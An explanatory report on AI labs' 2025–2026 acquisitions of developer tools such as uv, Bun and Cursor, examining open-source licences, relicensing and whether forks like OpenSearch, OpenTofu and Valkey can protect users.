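# Can open-source forking protect developers who depend on tools owned by AI labs?

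## What does an open-source licence let users do when a project's owner changes?

On 19 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Astral, which makes tools for Python programmers (OpenAI, 2026). The most important of these is uv, which installs the packages a Python project needs. In the Python community forum thread *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, one programmer wrote that because Astral's tools are open source, "the worst that can happen is that they get forked". Another replied that "just fork it" is a knee-jerk response to corporate takeovers, and that very few people would be able and willing to fork uv.

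Forking a project means copying its code and developing the copy without the original owner. Open-source licences let anyone do this without asking a new owner for permission, but they give users no say in what the owner does with the original. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) points out in *Two Kinds of “Relicensing”* that no common open licence contains a promise to keep working on a project. OpenAI wrote that it "plans to support" Astral's open-source products once the purchase closes, but the licences would not require it to.

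### Three families of licence

Copyright law lets the author of a program control who copies and changes it, so other people need a licence to use code even if it is posted online. The usual standard for an open-source licence is the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006). It requires the licence to let people modify the code and distribute the result, without excluding any group of people or field of use.

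Permissive licences, such as MIT, BSD and Apache 2.0, require little more than keeping the copyright notice and licence text. Anyone may distribute a modified version of an MIT program under different terms and without its source code, according to the summary in Runestone Academy's *Typical Open Source Licenses*. Section 4 of the *Apache License 2.0*, as listed in SPDX's public catalogue of licence texts, also lets people put their own terms on their modifications. A company can therefore take a permissively licensed project, improve it and sell the result as a closed product.

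Copyleft licences also let people use, change and sell the code, but anyone who distributes a changed version must offer its source under the same licence. The best known is the GPL, which applies this requirement only to distribution, so a company may run a modified GPL program on its own servers without sharing its changes. The AGPL extends the requirement to software that people use over a network. The Mozilla Public License (MPL) is a weaker copyleft licence whose requirements apply only to the files it covers, not to the rest of a larger program.

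Source-available licences let people read the code but restrict what they may do with it, usually to keep competitors out. A typical example is HashiCorp's *Business Source License* (2023), or BSL, which covers its infrastructure tool Terraform. Users may copy, modify and redistribute the code and run it in their own business, but may not use it to offer a paid product that competes with HashiCorp's. Each version moves to the Mozilla Public License (MPL) four years after its release. Such licences are not open source, because a ban on competing restricts the field of use.

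On a plain reading of HashiCorp's terms, users can still fork a BSL version, since products that nobody pays for do not count as competitive. But the fork would stay under the BSL, and no company could sell a competing hosted version of it or paid support for one. That excludes the firms with the most obvious reason to pay for a fork's upkeep.

### Why the last open version stays open

A company that relicenses a project normally changes the terms for new work only, so earlier releases keep the licence they came with. Mitchell calls this "going-forward" relicensing and counts MongoDB, Elastic, Redis and HashiCorp among the companies that have done it. HashiCorp, for example, announced that the BSL would apply to "future releases".

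If version 1.9 of a tool came out under the MIT licence and a new owner publishes version 2.0 as a closed product, anyone may still download version 1.9, change it and publish the result as a rival. The new terms cover only what the owner changes after 1.9, but that includes security fixes, so people who carry on from 1.9 must write their own. When HashiCorp changed its licence, it promised to add security fixes to the old MPL versions until the end of 2023. Mitchell (2023), in *HashiCorp's New Licensing*, called this a responsible gesture, though it gave users less than five months.

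Owners sometimes announce new terms for old versions too, but users may then choose between the old terms and the new ones. Many projects under version 2 of the GPL did this when version 3 appeared.

Whether an owner could cancel an old licence outright depends partly on its text. Apache 2.0 contains an "irrevocable" copyright grant, and rights under the *GNU General Public License version 3* are irrevocable as long as the user keeps to the conditions. The MIT and BSD licences have no term on revocation, and the general rule is that whoever gives a licence may take it back at will. Mitchell thinks this rule would probably not help an owner here, because open licences nearly always come about through contracts, which one side cannot drop just because it has changed its mind. Nobody could track down every copy, either. The lawyer McCoy Smith (2025) similarly wrote in *License Review Submission*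 that an owner cannot revoke terms for people who have already received the software under them.

Mitchell has some reservations about the conclusion. Code increasingly reaches people through a few central registries and the owners' own websites, which may make withdrawal more practical than lawyers assume. A large company might also send a rival a revocation notice just to slow it down. As of 2023, Mitchell knew of no owner that had made a practice of this.

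### Who can relicense

Outside contributors usually keep the copyright in their code and license it to everyone on the project's terms. A popular tool can therefore have hundreds of copyright holders, and how this affects a new owner depends heavily on the licence.

Suppose a company starts a tool and 50 outsiders contribute code without signing any agreement. A buyer then acquires the company and wants to make version 2.0 closed-source.

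If the tool is under the MIT licence, the buyer doesn't need signatures from the 50 contributors, because each has already allowed anyone to distribute their code in a product with other terms. The buyer can release version 2.0 under new terms as long as it keeps their copyright notices. Any of the contributors, or a competitor, could immediately do the same.

Suppose a buyer acquires a company whose GPL tool includes code from 50 outside contributors. The buyer can put new terms on the code that the company's employees wrote, but the outsiders licensed theirs only under the GPL, and any program that includes it must be distributed under the GPL too. The buyer therefore needs permission from all 50 to change the whole tool's licence. If three refuse and one can't be found, the buyer must remove those four people's code or rewrite it from scratch, the two options that *Changing a software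 license* describes, or leave the tool under the GPL.

Suppose all 50 contributors had signed a contributor licence agreement, a contract that gives the owner extra rights over their code. The buyer acquires these contracts along with the company. If they include the right to license the code on other terms, the buyer can release it under a different licence without new signatures, even if the project uses the GPL.

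Redis, a widely used database, was under the permissive BSD licence until 2024, when the company Redis Ltd moved it to source-available terms. In *Redis is no longer free software* (2024), a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, one reader asked whether the company had got permission from every contributor, and another replied that a permissive licence made that unnecessary. According to Redict (2024), a fork of Redis, the company owns the trademark but not the copyright in the code, and it used the same BSD permission as anyone else. Redict's developers also used that permission to put their version under a copyleft licence, the LGPL.

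The copyleft video player VLC had many hundreds of contributors and no central owner of their copyrights. Its developers changed the licence, but *VLC Multimedia Player Shows Changing Open Source License Is Hard, But Possible* (Techdirt, 2013) describes the process as difficult. The same article judged a change probably impossible for the Linux kernel, which had thousands of contributors, some of them dead. Jensen and Scacchi concluded from the kernel's case, in *License Update and Migration Processes in Open Source Software Projects*, that without a contributor agreement every contributor must consent to a change, which becomes less likely as their number grows.

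Terraform shows how a contributor licence agreement (CLA) can let a project's owner change its licence. In the blog post *Introducing a CLA to Open Source Contributions*, HashiCorp told contributors that it had no interest in "exotic licensing schemes" and would keep its software free and open source, then asked them all to sign. In August 2023 it used the rights they had granted to move Terraform from the MPL to the BSL. Jake Edge (2023), in *HashiCorp, Terraform, and OpenTF*, quotes the clause that made this possible, which gives HashiCorp a permanent right to sublicense and distribute each contribution. He notes that the clause is fairly typical of such agreements. HashiCorp had made its promise in the blog post, not in the agreement. Edge adds that even a sincere promise might not outlast a change of ownership.

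Astral's tools are under permissive licences, which let anyone fork them. Astral employee Douglas Creager presented this as a safeguard on the day the OpenAI acquisition was announced. *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, a blog post by Simon Willison (2026), quotes Creager's comment that the worst case becomes "fork and move on" instead of the software vanishing. That is true, but the same licences would also let OpenAI build a closed version of uv that includes everyone's contributions.

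### Hard forks and everyday forks

The word "fork" has two meanings, and people who argue about takeovers often switch between them. On GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, a programmer who wants to fix a bug presses "Fork" to get a personal copy, makes the change there and proposes it to the original project. Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020), in *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, call these copies social forks. A hard fork is an independent line of development, under other people's control, that often competes with the original. Some writers use "social fork" for the hard kind. From here on, "fork" means a hard fork.

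Hard forks are far rarer than everyday ones. Zhou and colleagues found more than 114,000 GitHub projects with over 50 forks each as of June 2019, but their classifier identified only 15,306 hard forks on the whole site. The fork count on a project's page is therefore a very poor guide to how many people are ready to take the project over. One participant in the Python forum thread reported having already forked uv but still having to work out how to build it. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since the 18 maintainers Zhou and colleagues interviewed described hard forks that grew slowly out of everyday ones without anybody planning a split.

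### What a project has besides its code

A licence covers the code. A working project also has:

- a name, often a trademark. Section 6 of Apache 2.0 withholds the right to use it, so a fork has to find another.
- a repository, the place where the code, the bug reports and the discussions sit, and where somebody holds the power to accept changes.
- a release channel, meaning the website, download servers and update mechanism through which new versions reach users.
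- an entry in a package registry, the public catalogue from which other programs fetch the tool automatically. Python's registry recorded more than 126 million downloads of uv in the month before the announcement, according to Willison. Whoever controls the entry decides what the next download contains.
- maintainers, the people with the authority and the knowledge to review changes and make releases.
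- money, which in a company's project mostly means salaries.

When two groups claim a project's name, ownership of the trademark or web domain usually settles the dispute, according to the "Forks" section of *Producing OSS*, Karl Fogel's handbook on running open-source projects. Fogel also warns that if one employer pays most of a project's developers and opposes a fork, those developers are unlikely to join it, even if they privately want to.

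A participant in the forum thread tried to count who would be left to maintain a fork of uv. GitHub listed 536 contributors, but only 57 accounts had made five or more changes. Subtracting two bots, the AI system Claude and nine public members of Astral's GitHub organisation left at most 45 people. Another participant counted from all 536 and saw plenty of candidates, but five changes is a low bar for someone who would have to maintain a package manager for years. In a separate forum thread, *OpenAI to acquire Astral*, a programmer saw no need to fork yet because Astral was putting in far more paid development time than any fork could get.

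When OpenAI bought Astral, it paid for parts of the project that no open-source licence provides, including the engineers, whom it said it wanted. One participant argued that if "we can always fork it" were meaningfully true, OpenAI would have forked uv and saved the purchase price. That argument goes too far when applied to users, because someone who only needs uv to keep working doesn't need to employ Astral's engineers.

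### Leaving, protesting and the threat of a fork

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two ways people respond when an organisation they depend on gets worse. They can leave (exit) or complain and press for change (voice). Each gives the people in charge a reason to do better. Voice is more effective when the people complaining could also leave, but Hirschman warned that if leaving is easy, those who care most about quality may go first and stop pressing for change.

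Users of any product can leave it for another, and one participant in the uv discussion called going back to pip, Python's older installer, a simple option. Users of open-source software can also take a copy of the product with them. In *Social and Political Infrastructure*, a chapter of Producing OSS, Fogel compares the leader of an open-source project to a ruler whose people can copy the whole country at any time and live in the copy under their own government. He says actual forks are rare because the leader compromises first. In *Governance without rules* (2019), Scott Peterson, a member of the legal team at the software company Red Hat, contrasts open-source projects with bodies that write industry standards. Participants in those bodies can rarely take the work elsewhere, so they need elaborate rules to protect themselves, whereas an open-source project can run on very few.

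The threat of a fork restrains an owner only if the owner believes it and has something to lose. Forks survive often enough to make the threat credible. In a study of 220 forks that Wikipedia mentioned in 2011, summarised by Zhou and colleagues, both the fork and the original stayed active in 43.6% of cases, and the fork outlived the original in another 13.8%. The true survival rate is surely lower, because Wikipedia mentions forks that people have heard of. In the projects Fogel's handbook describes, volunteers do much of the work, so an owner has reason to keep them. But Dawn Foster (2024) found in *The New Dynamics of Open Source* that the owning company's employees had made almost all the contributions to Elasticsearch (a search engine) and Terraform. Outsiders who left those projects would take very little labour with them, though they might still take customers.

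Foster counts about 18 projects that companies have moved from open-source to more restrictive licences since 2018. Users had the right to fork every one of them, but that right did not stop the owners. Owners who decide against such a move for fear of a fork seldom announce it, so there is no count of how often the threat has worked.

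## Which developer tools have AI labs bought, and how could that hurt users?

Between December 2025 and November 2026, AI labs bought or agreed to buy at least eight companies that make tools for programmers. OpenAI made five of these deals, Anthropic made two, and SpaceX, whose AI division trains the Grok models, made one.

In three cases the buyer already relied on the tool. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on Bun, a runtime that executes JavaScript outside a web browser and also installs packages and runs tests. Stainless turns the description of a web service into SDKs, the libraries that let other programs call that service. Anthropic (2026) wrote that Stainless had generated every official Anthropic SDK. OpenAI's Codex app uses two libraries from Pierre Computer Company, Trees and Diffs, to display a project's files and recent changes to them.

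The other five companies make things that coding agents need or compete with. Besides uv, Astral makes Ruff and ty, which check Python code. Promptfoo tests AI applications for security flaws. Cirrus Labs ran a service that tested each change to a customer's code, and made software for running virtual machines on Apple computers. Ona, formerly Gitpod, sells ready-made cloud environments for programmers and agents. Its co-founder explained that agents, like humans, "need a computer to do work" (Landgraf, in *Ona is joining OpenAI*). Cursor makes a code editor with its own agent.

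| Tool | Buyer and date announced | What it does | Licence | Hosted parts | Promise to users | Closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Anthropic, December 2025 | Runs, packages and tests JavaScript programs | MIT | None | "Will remain open source and MIT-licensed" | Yes |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI, 9 March 2026 | Tests AI applications for flaws | Open source (command-line tool and library) | Enterprise features, due to move into OpenAI's Frontier platform | To "continue building the open-source project" | Pending when announced |
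| Astral (uv, Ruff, ty) | OpenAI, 19 March 2026 | Installs Python packages, checks Python code | Permissive | pyx, a package registry for organisations | OpenAI "plans to support" the open-source products | Pending when announced |
| Cirrus Labs (Tart, Vetu, Orchard) | OpenAI, April 2026 | Virtual machines, automated testing | Source-available, due to become more permissive | Cirrus CI, Cirrus Runners | Looser licences and no more fees; Cirrus CI to close | Agreement announced |
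| Stainless | Anthropic, 18 May 2026 | Generates SDKs | Commercial service | The generator | None about existing customers | Announced without conditions |
| Ona | OpenAI, 11 June 2026 | Cloud environments for programmers and agents | Commercial platform | The platform, which can run in a customer's own cloud | Agents' work to stay under the customer's control | Yes, 10 August 2026 |
| Cursor | SpaceX, 16 June 2026 | Code editor with a coding agent | Proprietary | Cloud agents, code review | Other companies' models to remain available | Yes, 14 August 2026 |
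| Pierre (Trees, Diffs) | OpenAI, 4 November 2026 | Displays files and code changes | Open source | Code Storage | Libraries to stay open source; Code Storage to stay available while its features move into Codex | Pending when announced |

OpenAI agreed in September 2025 to buy Statsig, which helps companies run experiments on their software, for about $1.1 billion in stock. According to Simon Willison's blog post *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, OpenAI also hired the creator of the open-source project OpenClaw and was moving the project to a foundation.

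### What the promises commit the buyers to

Anthropic's promise about Bun is the most specific, because Anthropic named the licence. OpenAI (2026) promised to keep Pierre's libraries open source without naming a licence, so it could move them to a strict copyleft licence such as the AGPL and still keep that promise. A company that builds the libraries into a closed product would then probably have to stop taking new versions.

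OpenAI's promise that it "plans to support" Astral's tools is even looser. Later in the announcement, OpenAI says more firmly that it will "continue to support these open source projects", and Astral's founder, Charlie Marsh, wrote that the team would keep building in the open. Neither company named a licence or explained how much support it meant, so anything from one engineer merging security fixes to a full team adding features would count.

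The phrase "plans to" may only reflect a buyer's caution before a deal closes, when it doesn't yet control the other company. But the Pierre purchase was also awaiting regulatory approval when OpenAI announced it, and OpenAI still said outright that the projects would stay open source.

Users could enforce very little of what the buyers have promised. The MIT licence covers only the versions of Bun already released, and Anthropic has only publicly stated its intentions for later ones, as HashiCorp did when it promised to keep its software open. The buyers may have given the sellers firmer commitments in the purchase contracts, but users aren't parties to those.

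Paying customers have contracts, which can matter more than a licence. Cirrus Labs (2026) announced that it would support existing customers of Cirrus Runners, which provides machines for running tests, until their contracts ended. Its testing service, Cirrus CI, would shut down on 1 June 2026, less than eight weeks after the deal.

Besides covering the licence, Bun's own announcement promised that the same team would keep developing the tool publicly on GitHub and would keep pursuing compatibility with Node.js, the older runtime that Bun aims to replace. These promises probably matter more to everyday users than the licence does, but they are harder to enforce. They also left Anthropic free to carry out the rewrite of Bun that some users later disliked.

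### Why a lab has less reason to change a licence

The companies that relicensed, such as Elastic, Redis and HashiCorp, made their money from the software itself, often by selling a hosted version. An open-source licence allowed large cloud companies to sell the same software as a service without paying them. The new licences were meant to stop that. HashiCorp's, for example, bans competing paid products.

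An AI lab earns money from models and coding agents. Claude Code reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue (current sales projected over a year) six months after its public release, while Bun had no revenue when Anthropic bought it. Charging for Bun, or stopping cloud companies from using it, would earn Anthropic very little by comparison and would annoy the programmers it wants as Claude Code customers.

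The purchase may even have made a licence change less likely. Bun had raised $26 million, and its founder, Jarred Sumner, wrote that investors "eventually need a return". When asked about money, he usually said Bun would one day sell cloud hosting designed for its runtime. That business would have put Bun in roughly the same position as Elastic, with a hosted product to defend against larger hosts. Astral was on a similar path. It had raised three rounds of venture capital, and in August 2025 it introduced pyx as the first piece of a wider platform.

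Cirrus Labs is the best evidence for this argument, though it is only one small company. As an independent company, it charged licence fees for tools such as Tart and kept them under source-available terms. When it joined OpenAI, it dropped the fees and promised a more permissive licence.

A lab also has a competitive reason to interfere with a tool that its rivals use. FactoryAI and OpenCode, which compete with Claude Code, are both built with Bun. In the Astral announcement, OpenAI described Codex as the agent "most capable of working across the entire software developer lifecycle", an aim it can pursue by improving Codex or by slightly hindering other agents. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI to acquire developer tooling startup Pierre Computer* that observers saw the acquisition as a challenge to GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site. 吕 (2026), a Chinese business reporter, noted in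 *收购Pierre、挖角Anthropic，OpenAI切入微软编程腹地* that OpenAI has not announced any plan to compete with GitHub directly.

A lab could write a licence that bans competing coding agents, much as HashiCorp banned competing infrastructure products. But the ban would affect other labs, which have the money and engineers to maintain a fork. If OpenAI put such terms on uv, Anthropic could fork the last open version and would have a strong reason to. A lab can gain much of the same advantage by influencing the tool's direction, without provoking anyone to leave.

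### What users gain

The acquisitions have already helped users in some ways. Sumner wrote that Bun was hiring engineers with Anthropic's backing, though he also said the company had over four years of funding left, so it did not need the deal to survive. Tart's users no longer pay for it. Users of Bun and uv no longer have to worry about how a free tool will repay its investors, a concern among Python programmers since at least 2024.

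The buyer may also need the tool to work. As Sumner put it, "If Bun breaks, Claude Code breaks." He expected the relationship to resemble the one between Google's Chrome browser and V8, its JavaScript engine, but with more independence for Bun. The comparison is encouraging because V8 is open source and Node.js has run on it for many years.

This incentive covers only the parts that the buyer uses. Claude Code needs Bun to start quickly and to pack a program into a single file that runs on any machine. It has much less need for Bun's MySQL client or its development server for websites, which other users may rely on. Willison reported that Claude Code's performance had improved significantly since the purchase thanks to Sumner, Bun's founder. That helps Claude Code's users, but it also means that Sumner spent time on Anthropic's product.

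The incentive to maintain uv looks weaker because Codex's command-line program is written in Rust and doesn't need uv to run, although Codex often uses uv when it works on other people's Python projects. Stainless suggests that even a lab that depends on a tool can keep it for itself. Anthropic relied on Stainless as heavily as any customer did, but still shut down the hosted service that hundreds of other companies used.

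### How ownership can hurt, and whether a fork could help

The obvious harm is that the owner moves the tool to a closed licence. A fork of Bun, uv or Trees would in principle fully solve this problem, and labs have less reason to cause it than any other harm.

Neglect is more likely. The owner leaves the licence alone but fixes fewer bugs, lets outside contributions wait and falls behind new versions of the language. A fork can help with this too, if somebody will do the work, but it is hard to know when to start because neglect, unlike a licence change, doesn't happen on a particular day. By the time it is obvious, the alternatives may have declined. A participant in the Python forum thread *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty* recalled that the maintainer of Hatch, another Python project tool, had considered retiring it because everyone was using uv.

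A tool can be neglected after its new owner moves the staff to other work. Willison, who has seen this happen before, warned that a purchase of a product and its team can turn into a purchase of the team alone. OpenAI planned for Astral's engineers to join the Codex team, which needs their Rust skills. Cirrus Labs' staff joined a group building infrastructure for agents. Cursor bought Supermaven, an AI code-completion tool, in November 2024, before Cursor itself belonged to a lab. Supermaven's team went to work on Cursor, and the separate product closed about a year later. A fork provides the code but none of the original engineers' time, so it only partly addresses this harm.

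The owner can also put its own needs first when deciding what to develop, or make changes that other users don't want. Forks are best suited to this kind of dispute, because people who disagree can keep the old design and develop it their own way. With each release, they must then decide which of the owner's improvements to copy, and that gets harder as the two versions diverge.

Some users object to who owns a tool. One person in the forum thread worried about European users now that Astral was connected to the US Department of Defense through OpenAI. A fork that OpenAI didn't control would remove that objection, even if the code stayed the same.

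Favouring the lab's own agent is harder to deal with, because much of it can happen outside the tool. OpenAI intends to explore ways for uv, Ruff and ty to work "more seamlessly with Codex". If that means new features in uv that any agent can call, users of every agent benefit. It could also mean that Codex's developers learn of changes months before anyone else, or that the useful half of an integration is inside Codex, which uv's licence doesn't cover. A fork could remove unwanted features from uv, but it couldn't give other agents that early knowledge or the Codex half of the code.

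A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Astral to Join OpenAI* pointed out that this pull towards one provider wouldn't require bad faith. When one company owns an agent, its cloud environment and its testing tools, the agent gets faster feedback on its work, and users may well prefer the result.

Promptfoo raises a related problem because it finds faults in AI applications, and OpenAI, which bought it, makes the models inside many of them. OpenAI could be slow to add tests that its own models fail. OpenAI (2026) says over 25 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use Promptfoo's tools. Outsiders can read the open-source tests and add missing ones in a fork, but they can't do this for the enterprise features that OpenAI is building into Frontier.

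A fork cannot replace a hosted service that its owner shuts down, because users never had a copy of it. One such shutdown has already hurt conda-forge, a community project that packages scientific software. It lost the server for its longest tests in March 2026 and decided to try Cirrus Runners as a replacement. OpenAI bought Cirrus Labs on 7 April and the service began to wind down, timing that Rodríguez-Guerra (2026), a member of conda-forge's core team, called unlucky. Other companies agreed to sponsor the tests that run on ordinary processors, but by mid-June conda-forge had found no sponsor for those that need graphics chips. Tart's looser licence did not help conda-forge because it needed machines.

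Two more hosted products have uncertain futures. OpenAI promised Pierre's customers that Code Storage would remain available while it moved the features into Codex, but made no commitment beyond that. Willison noticed that neither company mentioned pyx when they announced the Astral deal, and he doubted that a private package registry made sense inside OpenAI.

Finally, a lab could use its ownership of a tool against its rivals. Willison's example of a bad outcome was OpenAI using uv as leverage against Anthropic. OpenAI could withhold little, because uv is open source and Anthropic could fork it. With a closed product, rivals and users can rely only on the owner's word. SpaceX renamed Cursor as Grok Build on 30 November 2026 and said that models from other companies would remain available in it. If SpaceX removed Anthropic's models, neither Anthropic nor the tool's users would have any code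 to fork.

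## Did the forks of Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis succeed?

Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis each moved a widely used program from an open-source licence to a source-available one. Each time, other companies forked the last open version, creating OpenSearch, OpenTofu and Valkey. Such forks are rare. Foster found only two other lasting forks after recent licence changes, both of products that Elastic and HashiCorp had relicensed along with Elasticsearch and Terraform.

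Whether a fork succeeds depends on what its users want from it. Some only need the software to stay maintained under an open licence. Others need an easy switch to the fork, and some hope it will push the owner to restore the old terms.

### Elasticsearch and OpenSearch

Elasticsearch is a search engine that companies run over their own documents and logs. Elastic published it under Apache 2.0 until February 2021, when it moved new versions to a choice of two source-available licences, its own and the Server Side Public License (SSPL), which MongoDB had written for its database. The SSPL requires anyone who sells the software as a service to publish the source code of everything they use to run that service. Cloud companies won't do that, so the licence effectively shuts them out.

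Elastic complained that Amazon, which sold a hosted version of Elasticsearch, profited from the project without collaborating on it. Foster reports a common belief that investors were also pressing Elastic for better returns. Foster describes the title of Elastic's announcement, "Doubling Down on Open", as misleading because neither licence was open source.

Amazon forked Elasticsearch 7.10.2 and announced the result, OpenSearch, on 12 April 2021 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The fork allowed Amazon to keep selling a similar service. Amazon owned OpenSearch until 16 September 2024, when it handed the project to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. For nearly three and a half years, people who switched had exchanged one corporate owner for another, although OpenSearch's licence would have let them fork it again.

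### Terraform and OpenTofu

Terraform reads files that describe servers, networks and databases, then creates them at a cloud provider. HashiCorp moved it from the MPL to the BSL in August 2023, explaining that "commercial open source models need to evolve" (quoted in Robertson, 2026, *What can an open source fork keep, and what stays behind?*). The BSL's ban on competing paid products mattered most to companies that sold services built around Terraform, such as Spacelift, env0, Scalr and Harness.

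Those companies organised the fork. They and many supporters first published a manifesto asking HashiCorp to return to an open licence. HashiCorp had not replied by 25 August, so they announced a fork that day and published the code on 5 September. The project joined the Linux Foundation on 20 September as OpenTofu, licensed under the MPL. According to env0, the steering committee had five seats, one each for env0, Gruntwork, Harness, Spacelift and Scalr.

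The founders also committed at least 18 full-time developers for at least five years (Linux Foundation, 2023). According to OpenTofu's website, Harness, Spacelift and env0 would each pay for five and Scalr for three. More than 140 organisations had pledged support of some kind.

About six months after OpenTofu forked from Terraform, LeanerCloud News' *Current OpenTofu contributors vs. pledged FTEs* compared the full-time staff pledged to the fork with GitHub's activity graphs. It found about five people actively working on OpenTofu. Several early contributors had stopped within months, and HashiCorp still seemed to be putting more work into Terraform than the whole community was putting into OpenTofu. The writer had expected the fork to outpace HashiCorp easily.

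HashiCorp's lawyers sent OpenTofu a cease-and-desist letter on 3 April 2024, accusing one of the fork's main developers of copying BSL code to build the "removed" block, a feature that makes the tool stop managing something without deleting it. The same day, InfoWorld published a similar accusation in a column by Matt Asay, an executive at MongoDB, which had relicensed its own database in 2018.

OpenTofu compared the code line by line and published the results. *Our Response to Hashicorp's Cease and Desist Letter* says that OpenTofu's developers had copied an older Terraform feature that was still under the MPL, and that HashiCorp seemed to have copied the same code for its own version, which would explain the similarity. InfoWorld then added a note to Asay's column that OpenTofu did not appear to have misappropriated anything. Runtime's *Why HashiCorp's threats to a Terraform fork fell flat*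 reported that HashiCorp declined to comment. No lawsuit seems to have followed, and OpenTofu released its next major version on 30 April.

The accusation failed, but the fork still had to pay for a lawyer and an investigation, and one developer faced a public accusation of theft for more than a week. OpenTofu's lawyer (2024) replied to HashiCorp that the project's contribution rules prohibit BSL code, that every contributor must certify where their code came from, and that reviewers had already rejected some proposals. The lawyer also offered to set up regular contact between the two groups of developers to settle such questions.

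This is a problem for any fork of a project that has gone source-available. The fork's developers can read the owner's new code but can't use it, and if they write a similar feature themselves, the owner can suspect copying. Joe Duffy, who runs the HashiCorp competitor Pulumi, told Runtime that matching Terraform feature by feature was "really dangerous territory" and that OpenTofu should ignore what Terraform did. That may be good legal advice, but it would make the fork steadily less useful as a replacement. A fork of Bun or uv would not face this problem while the AI labs keep their permissive licences, because it could copy every improvement the owner published.

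### Redis and Valkey

Redis is a database that keeps its data in memory, so programs can read it quickly. Websites often use it as a cache, a temporary store for results they will need again. In 2018, the company behind it wrote that the main program would always stay under the BSD licence, though it was already restricting its add-on modules. According to the law firm Goodwin (2024), the company changed the modules' licences in 2018 and 2022, then relicensed all of Redis on 20 March 2024.

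Users could now choose between the SSPL and Redis's own source-available licence, which forbids offering the software's functions to others as a service. Much like Elastic, the company complained that cloud providers "commoditize Redis' investments". In *Redis insists license changes were the “only way to compete with Amazon and Google”*, it told ITPro that open-source licensing made less and less sense when such large companies gave so little back.

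Eight days later, a group of Redis's outside contributors launched Valkey with the support of their employers. They started from Redis 7.2.4, kept the BSD licence and set the project up under the Linux Foundation from the beginning. Its backers include Amazon Web Services, Google and Oracle. Many of Valkey's first developers already knew the code well, an advantage OpenTofu lacked.

### Who does the work

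Foster's 2024 study shows how much of the work on each project came from one company, using commits, the recorded changes that make up a project's history. Foster downloaded the commits to each project's main repository and matched contributors to employers, first automatically, from GitHub profiles and email addresses, then by hand, from LinkedIn, web searches and conversations with people in the projects. The manual work was slow, so Foster limited it to people with at least ten commits in a period for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, or at least five for the other projects. These people are the "regular contributors" in the table.

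| Project and period | Regular contributors from the leading company | Their share of added lines | Other regular contributors | Their share of added lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, year before the change | Elastic, 67 | 96% | 3 | Under 1% |
| Elasticsearch, year after | Elastic, 65 | 96% | 2 | Under 1% |
| Elasticsearch, year to August 2024 | Elastic, 99 | 95% | 1 | Under 1% |
| OpenSearch, first year | Amazon, 7 | 80% | 2 | 7% |
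| OpenSearch, year to September 2024 | Amazon, 40 | 63% | 6 | 11% |
| Terraform, year before the change | HashiCorp, 21 | 93% | 2 | Under 1% |
| Terraform, year after | HashiCorp, 24 | 90% | 2 | Under 1% |
| OpenTofu, first year | Spacelift, 10 | 55% | 21 | 29% |
| Redis, year before the change | Redis, 6 | 80% | 12 | 12% |
| Redis, six months after | Redis, 7 | 75% | 0 | 0% |
| Valkey, first six months | Amazon, 13 | 18% | 16 | 60% |

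Of the three owners, only Redis lost much labour. In the year before the licence change, its 12 regular outside contributors made 54% of all commits and the company's own regulars made 28%. In the following six months, none of the 12 outsiders made five or more commits. A few made one to three soon after the announcement, which Foster takes to be work already in progress. Valkey had 29 regular contributors from 10 companies in its first six months, 18 of whom had previously worked on Redis.

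OpenTofu had 31 regular contributors from 11 organisations in its first year, and none of them had contributed to Terraform. This is probably Foster's most useful finding for anyone who depends on a tool that a single company writes. Earlier successful forks, such as LibreOffice and MariaDB, relied on people from the original project. OpenTofu's developers had to learn the code after they forked it, but they released a working version within five months. However, they had long used Terraform, and their employers' businesses depended on it.

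OpenSearch was between these extremes. Nine people who had contributed to Elasticsearch in the year before the change later contributed to OpenSearch. Five of them worked for Amazon, including one who had left Elastic for Amazon in November 2020. Foster thinks two of the nine, who each wrote a lot of code for the fork, probably gave it some continuity and knowledge of the older code.

The number of contributors is a poor measure of how much work gets done. HashiCorp's 24 regular contributors made 1,620 commits to Terraform in the year after the license change, about 68 each. OpenTofu's 31 made 540 in roughly the same period. At HashiCorp's pace, that would be the work of eight people, fewer than half of the 18 full-time developers the companies had promised. Three Harness employees made 17 commits between them, although Harness had pledged to pay for five developers for five years. This comparison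 is rough, because some developers make fewer, larger commits, Harness may have paid for other people's time, and OpenTofu also needed work outside its main repository, such as on its plug-in registry.

Elasticsearch outpaced its fork, OpenSearch, by a wider margin. In the last year measured for each project, Elastic's regular contributors made 7,616 commits to Elasticsearch, while regular contributors from Amazon and other companies made 1,165 to OpenSearch. A fork can be useful without matching the original's pace, and some of Elastic's work probably went into features that few OpenSearch users miss. But a user who wants the newest search features will usually find them in Elasticsearch.

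Line counts need even more care than commit counts because a few large changes can distort them. Google wrote 41% of the lines added to Valkey, but about two thirds of Google's lines came from two formatting changes. Redis's 80% share before the relicensing also reflects a few very large changes. In the year to September 2024, one person at the software company Aiven wrote nearly three quarters of the lines added by OpenSearch's other regular contributors, so OpenSearch could have lost most of that help if that person had resigned.

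Foster lists other limits. The study covers only three cases, and commits leave out bug reports, planning and help for other users. The minimum number of commits also excludes occasional contributors. These contributors made about half of all commits in OpenSearch's first year, and some of them may have worked for Amazon too. The data end in September 2024, so they can't show whether OpenSearch attracted more outsiders after it moved to the Linux Foundation.

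### The forks since 2024

All three forks survived beyond the period Foster studied. OpenSearch released version 3.0 in May 2025. Evidence on its popularity is limited, but in a survey by OpenLogic, which sells support for open-source software, about half as many respondents used OpenSearch as Elasticsearch in 2024. That is a lot of users for a three-year-old fork, though Amazon could offer it through its existing hosted service.

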